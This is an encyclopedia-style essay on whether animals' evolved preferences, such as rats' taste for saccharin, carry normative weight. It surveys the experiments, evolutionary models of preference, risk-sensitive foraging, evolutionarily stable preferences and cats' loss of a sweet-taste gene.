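# Evolved Preferences in Animals and the Normative Weight of Biological Function

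## Preferences, adaptations and the question of value

Natural selection explains many animal preferences. Rats like sweet food, and the usual explanation is that ancestral rats with a taste for sweetness ate more sugar and left more descendants. Philosophers and some biologists have asked whether such explanations also bear on questions of value. If rats evolved a liking for sweetness because it led them to sugar, is sugar therefore good for a rat? Does anyone have a reason to make sure the rat gets it? Some writers have answered yes to one or both questions, and others think the inference fails at an early step. The dispute draws on evolutionary biology, the science of animal welfare and several branches of philosophy.

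### A rat that works for saccharin

Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats learned a response with saccharin as their reward and kept responding for it. This was surprising, because rats that had merely learned to associate sweetness with food should have given up once the food stopped coming. In a later experiment, rats had saccharin for 165 days in a row, and their preference for it did not decline.

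The result was a serious problem for Clark Hull's theory of learning, which held that a reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger. In Hull's 1943 system, the tendency to make a response is the animal's current drive D multiplied by the strength H of the habit. Habit strength is H = 1 − 10^(−iN), where N is the number of rewarded trials and i is the individual animal's learning rate. If saccharin doesn't reduce hunger, trials with it don't count as rewarded, so N and H stay at zero and the rats should have learned nothing. The textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* recounts how Hull accepted the difficulty and revised the theory so that a reward only had to ease the sensations that go with a drive, such as hunger pangs. A stomach full of sweet water might do that. Sheffield thought saccharin was rewarding simply because it set off the act of consuming.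 Carl Pfaffmann, who studied the physiology of taste, thought the sweet taste itself was the reward. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* reviews evidence that fits Pfaffmann's view better than Hull's, since deprived and non-deprived rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates.

Saccharin provides no energy, but it can still affect the body. In *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, Valenstein and Weber gave rats a dose of insulin that killed about half of untreated animals and let them drink saccharin solution, glucose solution or water. Glucose protected the rats. Significantly more of the saccharin drinkers died than of the water drinkers, and the first deaths came sooner among the saccharin drinkers in each of the eight tests in which any rats died. Valenstein and Weber could only guess at the mechanism. One guess was that saccharin prompts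 the pancreas to release still more insulin, in which case the rat's body responds to the sweetener much as it would if sugar were on the way.

### Selection, fitness and the two kinds of "why"

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies, physiology and behaviour. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that the contributions parents and their offspring make to future generations are correlated. A population evolves for as long as all three hold. The principles are general enough to apply without a struggle over scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Comfort, enjoyment and a good life are relevant to the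 principles only so far as they affect survival and reproduction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry describes the view that most philosophers of biology favour, which treats fitness as a propensity, like fragility. A very fit rat can die in an accident before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. This view is a reply to critics of Darwin who complain that "the fitter leave more offspring" is an empty claim, as it would be if "fitter" simply meant "left more offspring". Average offspring numbers are not enough to work out the propensity exactly. Suppose that in one line each organism leaves two offspring every year, while in another the number alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over any two years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three. Philosophers still disagree about the general formula, but for most purposes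 an organism's fitness is its expected contribution of descendants, or of gene copies, to later generations.

An adaptation is a trait that is present because it raised the fitness of ancestors that had it. On the philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 definition, quoted in the Cambridge Companion chapter *Adaptation* (2008), a trait is an adaptation for a task if selection made it common because it helped to perform that task. So a trait can be an adaptation without benefiting its bearer today. In *Sex and Death* (1999), Sterelny and Griffiths contrast the blink reflex, an adaptation for protecting the eye, with the human appendix, which on their account is an adaptation that no longer helps anyone because people no longer need to digest cellulose.

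If the usual explanation is right, the rat's taste for sweetness is an adaptation for getting digestible sugar. Sweetness is then a proxy, a cue that rats pursue because it was associated with fitness in the past. Drinking saccharin is not an adaptation, because ancestral rats never encountered it. Artificial sweeteners activate the receptors that evolved to respond to sugar, but their effect differs between species. Rats, for example, show little interest in aspartame, which tastes very sweet to humans. Each case needs its own evidence to show whether a preference is an adaptation or only a by-product of something else that selection favoured.

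All of this is compatible with the explanation that the rat drinks because saccharin tastes good. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what mechanisms cause it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it has changed over the history of the lineage, and how it helps animals survive and reproduce. The first two concern the individual animal, and the last two concern evolution. Marian Stamp Dawkins used these questions in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* (2023) to clarify debates about farm animals. In the saccharin rat, the mechanism involves taste receptors and the brain's reward circuits. Young rats already prefer saccharin to a solution of lactose, the sugar in their mothers' milk, so they are very unlikely to have learned the preference by associating the taste with milk. Human infants, apes and rats make similar mouth movements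 when they taste something sweet, which suggests that the liking evolved before rats did. It helped the rat's ancestors survive and reproduce by leading them to sugar, which provides calories. This last answer can be true even if the rat has no interest in calories or in how many descendants it has.

Tinbergen's question about survival can be taken in two ways. Tinbergen investigated by experiment how a trait benefits its bearers now, whereas the definition of an adaptation concerns benefits to their ancestors. In the saccharin rat the two come apart completely, because the present gain in energy is nil and the past gain is still what explains the behaviour. (*The Etiological Theory of Function and Niko Tinbergen's Four Questions* raises the related doubt whether a theory that defines function by history can keep Tinbergen's questions about function and evolution separate.)

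### What it means to say that the rat prefers saccharin

A rat that drinks from the saccharin bottle and ignores the water bottle has shown a preference in the simplest sense, by choosing. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behavior based on choices alone, hoping to avoid any assumptions about utility. It became known as revealed preference theory. Experimenters can record choices, but the results vary with the test. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that taste without nutrition was enough to make animals prefer a food and eat more of it. But it was a much weaker reward for work, and responding did not rise over time as it did with sucrose. Saccharin would therefore look like a closer match for sugar in a bottle test than in a test where the animal has to work.

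David Spurrett's *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) uses "preference" for an internal state that represents the likely value of an outcome or action and helps determine what the animal does next. This is the more useful sense for evolutionary purposes. Such a state ranks options and guides choice between them, whether or not it is conscious. An animal that ran entirely on fixed reflexes might behave consistently and still lack preferences in this sense. The requirement is modest, though, and Spurrett thinks some insects plausibly meet it.

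A conscious desire belongs to the animal as a whole, the animal is often aware of it, and in humans it figures in the reasons people give for what they do. Researchers dispute whether rats have conscious desires. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that science cannot determine whether animals feel anything when they react, but accepts verbal reports as the best evidence of feeling in people. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that this is a double standard, since nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either. But Berridge also presents evidence that humans can be motivated without awareness. Under some conditions, cocaine addicts will work for infusions of the drug, and choose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel any effect. So an animal's readiness to work for something does not by itself show that the animal consciously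 wants it.

It also does not establish that the animal enjoys the thing when it comes. Berridge had expected wanting and pleasure to go together and found that they did not. His laboratory measured pleasure, or at least its outward signs, by how a rat licks and moves its tongue when it tastes something sweet. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, made these movements normally but showed no inclination to eat. Electrical stimulation that raised dopamine made rats eat avidly without increasing their signs of pleasure. Berridge writes "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks for these two processes, to leave open whether the rat is conscious of either. The distinction matters for the rat's own good, because a rat driven to drink something it does not enjoy is in a very different position from one that enjoys it.

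### Supposed to, good for, ought to

Suppose that the rat does have an inner preference for sweet things, and that the preference evolved because it led ancestral rats to sugar. People who reason from such facts to conclusions about value may have any of these claims in mind:

- The rat's preference is supposed to lead it to sugar.
- Sugar is good for the rat.
- Others ought to give the rat sugar, or at least not keep it away.

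The claim about what the preference is supposed to do relies on a functional standard. Hearts are supposed to pump blood, and a heart that cannot do so is malfunctioning. On one influential view, the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the trait. "Supposed to" in this sense does not imply approval. Someone with a tapeworm can agree that its hooks are supposed to grip the wall of the gut and still take medicine to get rid of it.

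The claim that sugar is good for the rat is about welfare, or how well the rat's life goes for it. One can accept that the taste for sweetness has a biological function and still reject this claim. The rats that Valenstein and Weber injected with insulin needed sugar urgently, and glucose kept them alive, whereas more sugar harms a rat with untreated diabetes. If function depends on what ancestral rats gained, the taste for sweetness has the same function in both animals, because they share those ancestors. The value of sugar to each rat depends on its condition. Welfare can also go beyond function. If a rat enjoys the taste of saccharin, the drink may be good for it in some way even though its preference has not led it to any food.

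The confusion has practical consequences. Food companies advertise that their chickens can peck, perch and dust-bathe, assuming that behaviour natural to a species is good for its members. Dawkins objects that being caught by a predator is also natural, and that wild animals hide, scratch and search constantly for food when they are frightened, uncomfortable or short of some nutrient. In Dawkins's view, the companies' argument lacks evidence that the behaviour matters to the chickens. Some writers on welfare would reject this test, because they define a good life for an animal as one in which it expresses its evolved nature. Their definition ties a behaviour's biological function much more closely to the animal's welfare, but they need to explain why a hen's evolved nature should determine what is good for it.

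The claim that others ought to provide sugar concerns moral reasons, which count for or against how an agent acts toward others. People can accept everything in the previous paragraphs about the rat's function and welfare and still reject this claim. A farmer who sets a trap in the barn can agree that grain is good for rats but think that nobody owes a rat anything. A farmer who feels bad about the trap and sets it anyway is a different case, because that farmer has accepted the moral reason and acted on a stronger one. Some philosophers hold a more systematic version of the first farmer's position, on which duties exist only among beings who can make and keep agreements. Others accept that people have reason not to hurt rats but deny that they have any reason to feed wild ones.

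For human morality there is a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* entry separates the scientific project of explaining why people have moral sentiments and make moral judgements from the philosophical project of working out which moral claims are justified, and it warns that there are "no simple or straightforward moves" from one to the other. That leaves room for complicated ones. Spelled out for the rat, an argument that goes all the way from evolution to duty looks something like this:

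1. The rat has an internal state that ranks sweet things above others.
2. This state is an adaptation. Rats have it because it led their ancestors to digestible sugar.
3. So the state has the function of leading the rat to sugar, and it fails to do what it is supposed to do when it leads the rat to saccharin.
4. So the rat's preference is a preference for sugar, and only sugar would satisfy it.
5. So getting sugar is good for the rat.
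6. So others have a moral reason to provide sugar, or not to withhold it.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims, which experiments and comparisons between species can support or undermine. Every later step needs a bridge premise, which links the earlier claims to the new kind of claim. Step 3 might rest on the selected-effects theory, and step 4 on teleosemantics, the theory that a mental state's biological function fixes what it represents. Step 5 needs a view about what makes a life go well, and step 6 needs a view about whose lives count and what others owe them. Some authors go straight from step 3 to step 5 because they hold that what a trait was selected to achieve is already in its bearer's interest. Others start at step 5 with evidence about the animal's health or enjoyment and don't appeal to its evolutionary history.

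The description of the 1950 experiments depends on step 4. A preference has a satisfaction condition, an outcome that would count as fulfilling it. If the condition is sugar, the substitute Sheffield and Roby gave their rats left the preference unsatisfied, however eagerly the rats drank. If the condition is a sweet taste, the preference was satisfied.

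## How natural selection produces preferences

### Why an animal would rank its options

Animals can make some choices without ranking their options. Some sea slugs eat nearly everything they come across, and they would eat their own eggs if laying did not release a hormone that suppresses feeding. Because of this hormone, the slug does not have to represent eggs as bad food. Such mechanisms work and use few resources, so it is not obvious why a rat should have an inner state that ranks sweet water above plain.

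Spurrett argues that preferences help an animal choose its actions efficiently, so that it gets more of what it needs while using and risking less. Because an animal has one body and limited time, doing one thing keeps it from doing others. Each action also uses some mixture of energy, water and time, and may expose the animal to predators. The returns vary too, from calories and rest to mates and nest material, and their value depends on the animal's condition. A water hole with a lion nearby may be worth a visit for an animal close to dying of thirst, but not for one that drank an hour ago. Preferences let an animal weigh these returns against what it uses and risks, provided that its rankings shift with its needs and surroundings.

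An animal can compare a drink with a nap only if it values both on a common scale. Calories cannot be that scale, because an animal may be short of food today and short of water or time tomorrow. The scale has to be more abstract than any particular good, and Spurrett, following economists, calls it utility. In 1996 Shizgal and Conover reported on rats that chose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, sometimes with the two combined as one option. The rats traded one reward against the other in an orderly way, and Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain must represent all competing rewards on a single dimension. Spurrett needs only the weaker claim that a common scale is one workable solution.

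Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this account. When Platt and Glimcher trained monkeys to choose between two targets by looking at one of them, neurons that help control eye movements were more active before the movement with the higher expected juice reward. Later work found that such neurons also reflect the value of social rewards. In a related experiment, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz offered two monkeys gambles over amounts of juice and inferred from their choices how much each monkey valued each amount (described in Robson and Robalino, *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, 2025). When the monkeys later received juice unexpectedly, the firing of their dopamine neurons varied with the amount in much the same way as those values.

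A fixed order of priorities might do the same job with fewer resources. Kim Sterelny suggested in 2003 that most animals can rely on a hierarchy of drives, because the parts of a body all benefit from its survival and so send one another honest signals about what it needs. Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be hard to read. Saccharin activates sugar receptors, and the response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium the animal already has in its body. A strict hierarchy also rules out trade-offs. If safety always came before food, an animal would starve rather than run a tiny risk, but very hungry animals take risks that well-fed ones avoid. And an animal with fixed priorities among its activities would still have to choose within each one. Herring gulls, for example, prefer to brood some eggs over others according to size, shape, colour and speckling.

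Preferences are useful only for body parts that have alternative uses, and only where simple cues do not already settle what to do. A car's airbag has one job and one trigger, so a system for comparing options would not improve it. Selection will favour preferences only if their benefits outweigh the burden of the extra brain tissue and if mutation can produce the required machinery. Spurrett thinks many lineages have met these conditions. Bees, ants, crabs, crayfish, and octopuses and their relatives can all learn from rewards, which requires an animal to compare what it expected with what it got.

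In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that information about the world would not be worth acquiring for an animal that had no way of setting priorities among its possible actions. The argument concerns what preferences would be good for rather than how they arose, and Spurrett says little about whether they evolved once or many times. But it corrects an imbalance, since philosophers have written far more about why beliefs evolved than about why preferences did.

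### Why real rankings have gaps and contradictions

No known animal ranks all its options consistently, as it would if efficiency were all that mattered. Spurrett attributes this failure to the resources needed to build and run a brain.

The limited range of nerve cells may distort preferences. A cell in the retina cannot signal the absolute brightness of everything from starlight to noon, so it signals brightness relative to a recent average. Nerve cells that represent value seem to work in a similar way. This may explain why adding a poor option can make two good ones harder to tell apart. It may also explain why many animals prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, then switch when the smaller one gets close.

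Robson and Robalino have a simple model of such limited precision. Rewards vary in size, and an animal can only tell which of several bands a reward falls into. If two rewards fall into the same band, the animal has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. With a single boundary between two bands, the best place for the boundary is the median reward, and the animal then chooses the worse option a quarter of the time. With N boundaries in the best positions, the chance of error is 1/(2(N + 1)), so nine boundaries reduce it to 5%. More boundaries reduce mistakes but require a brain that uses more resources. The best positions also depend on which rewards are common, so the boundaries should move when the animal's environment changes. Such an animal can therefore tell two rewards apart in one environment and be indifferent between the same two rewards in another.

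Animals also save effort by grouping their options. An animal may first choose between foraging and resting, and only then between foods, without comparing a particular berry with a particular sleeping place. Danger above some threshold may trigger flight without any comparison. An omnivore with an otherwise simple life could therefore have a finely graded ranking of foods but crude rules for when to stop eating. Brains probably also evaluate options in several places at once, and the evaluations can conflict. Spurrett's example is an addict who has given up a drug but whose attention still turns to anything associated with it.

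### Warmth, sex and sweetness instead of descendants

Natural selection can produce preferences for things that raised fitness, such as food, without producing a preference for leaving as many copies of one's genes as possible. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, the philosopher David Papineau imagines "super-rational" creatures that have no desire for food or company as such, and always choose whichever action seems most likely, given their information, to pass on their genes. By contrast, he describes insects as running on fixed routines that they can barely adjust to new information, though evidence that bees and ants learn from rewards suggests that this understates their flexibility. Humans are in between. They use information flexibly, but in pursuit of short-term goals such as warmth, sex and chocolate ice-cream. People who go on eating chocolate after they learn that it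 makes them fat, and so does nothing for their reproductive success, are not super-rational.

Papineau uses this picture in a theory of what desires represent, but the explanation of the short-term goals doesn't depend on that theory. These goals correlated well enough with reproductive success, although not all sex can lead to offspring, and our ancestors' brains would have been overtaxed by working out the consequences of every action for their genes. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open how much understanding an animal would need before a single desire for descendants served it better than the short-term goals. Economists have built models that address this question.

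Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The owner cannot see what happens from day to day and so gives the manager an incentive and some freedom. Similarly, no inherited instruction could specify which valley has ripe fruit this week, but an animal can find out for itself. It has little chance, however, of learning in one lifetime that a varied diet leads to more surviving young. Over many generations, animals that inherited a liking for variety left more descendants. An animal therefore does better if it inherits its tastes and learns where to satisfy them. The comparison is only an analogy, since selection has no plans, and it applies only to features of the environment that lasted long enough for selection to act on them.

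An animal could still, in principle, care only about offspring and learn from experience which foods produce them. The trouble is that animals have too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options:

- Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one offspring with probability 1/3, an average of 5/3.
- Option B yields two offspring with probability 1/3 and one offspring with probability 2/3, an average of 4/3.

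An animal that tries each option once, commits to the one that did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B, the worse option, a third of the time. If we ignore the trials themselves, its descendants multiply by an average of 14/9 per generation, while those of an animal born preferring A multiply by 5/3. If the two groups start out equal in size, the second is about four times as large after twenty generations.

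The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a reason that does not depend on small families. They consider an animal that can misjudge its situation. In their model, it decides once whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it declines. It does not know p or q, but it receives a signal about each and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0. Eating can also have its own utility, y, which we can think of as the pleasure of the meal. The animal eats if y + δ is greater than zero, where δ is its estimate of p − q.

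Selection favours whichever value of y gives the highest chance of success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this value satisfies the equation

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0.

In words, the animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for its survival. If the animal interprets its signals perfectly, the solution is y = 0, meaning it needs no pleasure in food, because it will eat whenever eating helps it to survive and reproduce. So Papineau's super-rational creature would outcompete us, but only if it had no illusions. If an animal makes systematic errors, some liking or dislike for eating itself will almost always improve its choices.

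In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is pure noise, also uniform from 0 to 1, and the animal treats the signal as accurate. An animal that cares only about survival succeeds half the time. When its two estimates are equal, it thinks eating makes no difference, but in those cases p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6 on average. The best correction is y = 1/3, a pleasure in eating worth a third as much as survival, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An animal that knew the true value of q would succeed about 55.6% of the time. The pleasure therefore recovers less than half of the success lost to ignorance, but an advantage of that size, repeated every generation, is enough for the taste to spread.

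Natural selection can produce an inherited liking more easily than an inherited understanding. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the degree of liking that results in more healthy young, however complicated the process by which carrots contribute to that result. Innate knowledge of vitamin A would require a far longer series of lucky mutations.

The model also implies that the strength of a preference is a poor measure of the biological importance of its object, which matters for any argument from evolved preferences to value. The best utility for an act corrects for the animal's mistakes about it, so it need not match how much the act contributes to fitness. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex does not need to enjoy courtship, even though courtship is essential. When an animal's information is nearly worthless, the best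 utility can be overwhelming. People cannot hold off blinking for more than a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels connect this with how rarely anyone has reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

Natural selection can even favor preferences that depend on what else is available. Suppose people's beliefs about the dangers of a hunt are fairly reliable, because the dangers change and people can observe them, but their belief that food will stay plentiful is unreliable, because famines are rare and come without warning. A very strong liking for meat would send people on hunts they rightly think too dangerous, while a weak one would let them pass up meat already in front of them. A person who likes meat moderately, but feels worse for leaving a visible steak uneaten, does better on both counts. Such a person may reasonably stay out of a restaurant to avoid the temptation. On this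 account, some inconsistency in preferences is an adaptation and has nothing to do with the limits of nerve cells or with modern life. Samuelson and Swinkels offer this as a possible explanation, based on a model with one decision and one rule for every signal, and do not test it on real choices.

### Preferences for variable food

An animal's best choice can also depend on how close it is to starving. Behavioural ecologists have studied this by giving animals a choice between a steady source of food and a variable one. They use "risk" to mean variability, so an animal is risk-prone if it prefers the variable source when both provide the same amount of food on average.

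Imagine a small bird in winter that must have gained energy R by nightfall to live until morning. Each source of food gives it a total with a certain mean and standard deviation (s.d.), and the totals follow a normal distribution. The chance that the total falls short of R depends only on

z = (R − mean)/s.d.,

and it rises as z rises, so the bird should choose the source with the lower z. Take two sources with a mean of 10, one steady and one variable.

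| Energy needed | Steady source (s.d. 1) | Variable source (s.d. 4) |
|---|---|---|
| R = 8 | z = −2, shortfall 2% | z = −0.5, shortfall 31% |
| R = 12 | z = 2, shortfall 98% | z = 0.5, shortfall 69% |

When the bird needs 8, the average is enough and variation only adds risk, so the steady source is much safer. When it needs 12, the average is too little to survive on, and the variable source gives it about a 31% chance of surviving, compared with 2% from the steady source. The bird should then accept even a lower average to get more variation. A source with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4 has z = 0.75 and a 77% chance of falling short, compared with 98% for the steady source. In 1981 David Stephens summarized the case of equal means as the energy-budget rule, which holds that an animal should be risk-averse if it expects to meet its requirement and risk-prone if it does not.

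Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published the first direct test in 1980, using yellow-eyed juncos, small North American seed-eating birds. The same individuals preferred the constant reward when they could expect to get enough energy for the day and the variable reward when they could not. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) points out a flaw in the method. To keep each bird on a set energy budget, the experimenters made the wait after each reward proportional to its size, so the variable option varied in its delays as well as its amounts. Caraco and colleagues avoided this problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead. Juncos chose between a feeding station that always offered four millet seeds and one that offered either one or seven with equal probability. They preferred the variable station at 1°C, when birds need more energy to keep warm, and the constant one at 19°C.

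Evidence from other species supports the rule much less clearly than the juncos do, which makes it a less impressive case of a preference that follows from a calculation about survival. When Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies, they found that animals were mostly risk-averse about amounts of food, sometimes indifferent, and only in some studies sensitive to their energy budget. The animals were always risk-prone about delays. When Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed the tests of the rule again in 2013, they found that most of the studies did not show the predicted switch and that the share of failures had grown over time, even though journals had probably been more willing to publish successes. Kacelnik and El Mouden also thought that the early experiments should never have been expected to support the rule, mainly because the theory implausibly assumed that the birds already knew the probabilities,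 which real birds have to learn.

Kacelnik and Bateson's best general explanation for why animals treat variable amounts and variable delays differently is Weber's law, and it has little to do with starvation. The law holds that animals perceive and remember quantities with an error roughly proportional to their size. Suppose a bird chooses between a constant option that gives four seeds and a variable one that is equally likely to give one or seven, and its memory of each quantity is typically off by half the true amount. It will remember four seeds as more than one seed about 93% of the time, and as more than seven seeds about 23% of the time, so the constant option will seem better in about 58% of comparisons. If the quantities are seconds of waiting, where less is better, the variable option will seem better in 58% of comparisons. The bird would then be risk-averse about food and risk-prone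 about delays as a by-product of how its memory works.

This explanation also has problems. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, list experiments in which pigeons, rats, several primates and Siberian jays preferred an even gamble between a large and a small amount to a certain reward with the same average, the opposite of what Weber's law would predict. They conclude that there is still no simple general account of the mechanism or its evolutionary advantage.

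The best food source also depends on what an animal stands to gain or lose. Suppose that a bird needs a certain amount of food to survive the night and a larger amount to breed as well, and that survival alone is worth 5 units of future reproduction and survival with immediate breeding is worth 7. A steady source that ensures only survival is worth 5. A moderately variable source that always ensures survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6. A highly variable source that allows breeding half the time and leads to starvation the other half is worth 3.5. The moderately variable source is therefore best. The arithmetic of the energy-budget rule is correct for a bird with a single threshold at nightfall, but many animals may not be in that position, and those that are may not have preferences precise enough to match the rule.

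### Spite, altruism and what partners can see

In all these cases, the outcome of the animal's choice depends on the weather or on facts it doesn't know. When it deals with other animals, its preferences can also affect what they do, and this changes which preferences selection favours. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews models in which individuals inherit preferences, choose accordingly and leave descendants in proportion to the results. In these models, a fitness-maximiser is any individual whose preferences rank outcomes by their effect on its own fitness. It may do this through proxies and needs no concept of fitness.

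Take two individuals who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y, the first has fitness

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x².

Here x² is the fitness lost through effort, and y/2 reflects the fish the other has already taken. If both maximise fitness, each chooses the best effort given the other's, so both settle on an effort of 4 and get a payoff of 16.

Suppose a rare spiteful type appears, and partners can recognise it. It values its own fitness but subtracts half of its partner's, so it will give up a little fitness to reduce its partner's by more. The spiteful individual fishes harder, and its partner does best to fish less because there are fewer fish left. Their efforts settle at about 4.52 for the spiteful individual and 3.87 for its partner. The spiteful individual's fitness is (140 × 110)/31², or about 16.02, while its partner's is about 14.98. Since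 spiteful individuals are rare, nearly all fitness-maximisers are still paired with one another and have a fitness of 16. The spiteful type therefore has slightly more descendants on average, and it spreads.

The spiteful type does not take over completely. Two spiteful individuals who meet earn only about 14.81 each, and on these numbers the type stops gaining once it makes up about 13% of the population. A milder form of spite does better in the long run. For this game, Alger gives −0.2 as a stable weight on the partner's fitness. When everyone has this preference, each puts in an effort of about 4.17 and earns about 15.6, less than the 16 that each would earn in a population of fitness-maximisers. So a preference can be stable under natural selection even though everyone would be better off if no one had it.

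Selection favours spite here because one person's effort reduces the return on the other's. If efforts reinforce each other, as Alger suggests they did for Arctic whale hunters, altruism spreads for a similar reason. An individual who visibly cares about a partner will work hard, which raises the partner's return on effort. If the other's effort in the fishing game adds y/2 to the return instead of subtracting it, the stable weight on the partner's fitness is +1/3. Each then earns about 46.9, against 44.4 for a pair of fitness-maximisers. These results cover only preferences that put some fixed weight on the partner's fitness. Other economists have shown that when preferences are visible, fitness-maximisers are open to invasion in a wide class of games.

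All of this depends on preferences being visible. If the partner cannot tell that it is dealing with a spiteful individual, it goes on fishing with an effort of 4. The spiteful individual's best response, given its preferences, is 4.5, which earns it 15.75. This is less than it would have earned without spite, so the type dies out. When preferences are hidden, pairing is random and the population is large, fitness-maximisers resist any newcomer who behaves differently from them. How visible preferences are depends on the animals. Relatives who live together for years can learn each other's dispositions, but strangers who meet once have little chance to do so.

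Relatives also differ from strangers in another way, because they tend to share inherited preferences. Let r be the probability that a rare type meets its own kind. For full siblings, in the simplest case, r is 1/2. If preferences are hidden and r is above zero, selection no longer favours fitness-maximisers. It favours a type that Alger and Jörgen Weibull named *Homo moralis*, whose preferences are

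(1 − r) · w(x, y) + r · w(x, x).

The first part is the individual's actual fitness, and the second is what its fitness would be if its partner acted as it does. Alger compares this to Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act the same way. In the fishing game with r = 1/2, each *Homo moralis* reduces its effort to about 3.64 and earns about 16.5, more than individuals earn in either the spiteful or the fitness-maximising population.

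In the fishing game, an altruist who gives the partner's fitness a weight of r makes the same effort as *Homo moralis*. They behave differently in the stag hunt, where a hunter can catch a hare alone for a payoff of 1 or earn more by hunting a stag, but only if the partner hunts it too. In a population of altruists who all hunt hares, no single altruist has a reason to change, because hunting the stag alone would benefit neither hunter. *Homo moralis* considers what would happen if both hunted the stag, so it switches to the stag when the stag is worth 3 to each hunter and r = 1/2.

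## Telling adapted preferences from by-products and manipulation

A model can show that a preference would spread under certain conditions. Showing that a real animal's preference spread for that reason requires evidence about its ancestors, which nobody can observe.

### What the claim requires

If a preference is an adaptation, ancestral animals must have inherited different versions of it, and those with the favoured version left more descendants because of something it led them to do.

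It is hard to tell whether a preference became common because it helped. Sober illustrated the problem in 1984 with a child's toy, a stack of trays with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the lowest tray, and in this toy all the smallest balls happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but *for* small size. A preference can likewise become common because it goes along with something else that helped.

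Quantitative genetics, following the work of Russell Lande, has an equation for this. Let p be the strength of a preference and t some other trait. Over one generation,

change in average p = V·b_p + C·b_t.

V is the heritable variation in the preference, and C is the genetic covariance between the preference and the other trait. Each b is the effect of one trait on relative fitness with the other held constant. If b_p is zero, the preference has no direct effect on fitness, but with C = 0.2 and b_t = 0.1, it still strengthens by 0.02 units per generation as a by-product.

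A preference can also spread by chance. In a population of N breeding animals, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually reaching every member, which is 1% when N is 50. Most helpful mutations disappear, and one that raises fitness by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading.

Learning is easier to rule out, because experimenters can raise animals without the relevant experience and see whether the preference still appears. Biologists may wrongly dismiss a preference left over from an earlier environment because they find no benefit today, or they may find a benefit today and assume that it explains the preference. Selection may also have used up the heritable variation in a preference, and human breeders can change a domestic animal's preferences for their own purposes.

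### Why cats ignore sugar

Domestic cats taste salt, sour and bitter things much as other mammals do, and they like certain amino acids, but they are indifferent to sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to a single gene. Mammals detect sweetness with a receptor made of two proteins. In cats, the gene for one, *Tas1r3*, looks intact and is active in the taste buds, but the gene for the other, *Tas1r2*, is missing a stretch of 247 DNA letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so everything after the gap is misread until a false stop signal ends the protein early.

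Li and colleagues then tested whether cats use the gene. With more than 70 primers, short pieces of DNA designed to pick up the gene's RNA copies, they found no such copies in the taste tissue. An antibody against the cat protein marked nothing in cat taste buds, although it marked some taste buds in rats. Six more unrelated cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion.

The mechanism is unusually clear, but it does not explain why the broken gene spread. The ancestors of cats may already have lived on meat, so that a broken sugar receptor did them no harm and the gene spread by drift. Or the gene may have broken first, and the resulting indifference to sweetness helped turn them into strict carnivores. Li and colleagues could not tell which came first. Dogs have an intact gene and like sweet food, so the gene broke after the cat and dog lineages separated, but that could have been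 at any point over a very long period.

*Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* describes independent losses of the same gene in several strict carnivores, presumably because they had no need to detect plant sugars. This gives some support to the view that the diet changed first. However, *A Matter of Taste* points out that the Canadian otter and the ferret also eat meat but have an intact gene. It also reports a test by Jiang and colleagues on the order Carnivora, which includes cats, dogs and bears. They compared DNA changes that alter the protein with changes that do not. If the protein had not mattered, the two rates would have been about equal. Changes that alter the protein were significantly rarer, which suggests that selection had removed many of them.

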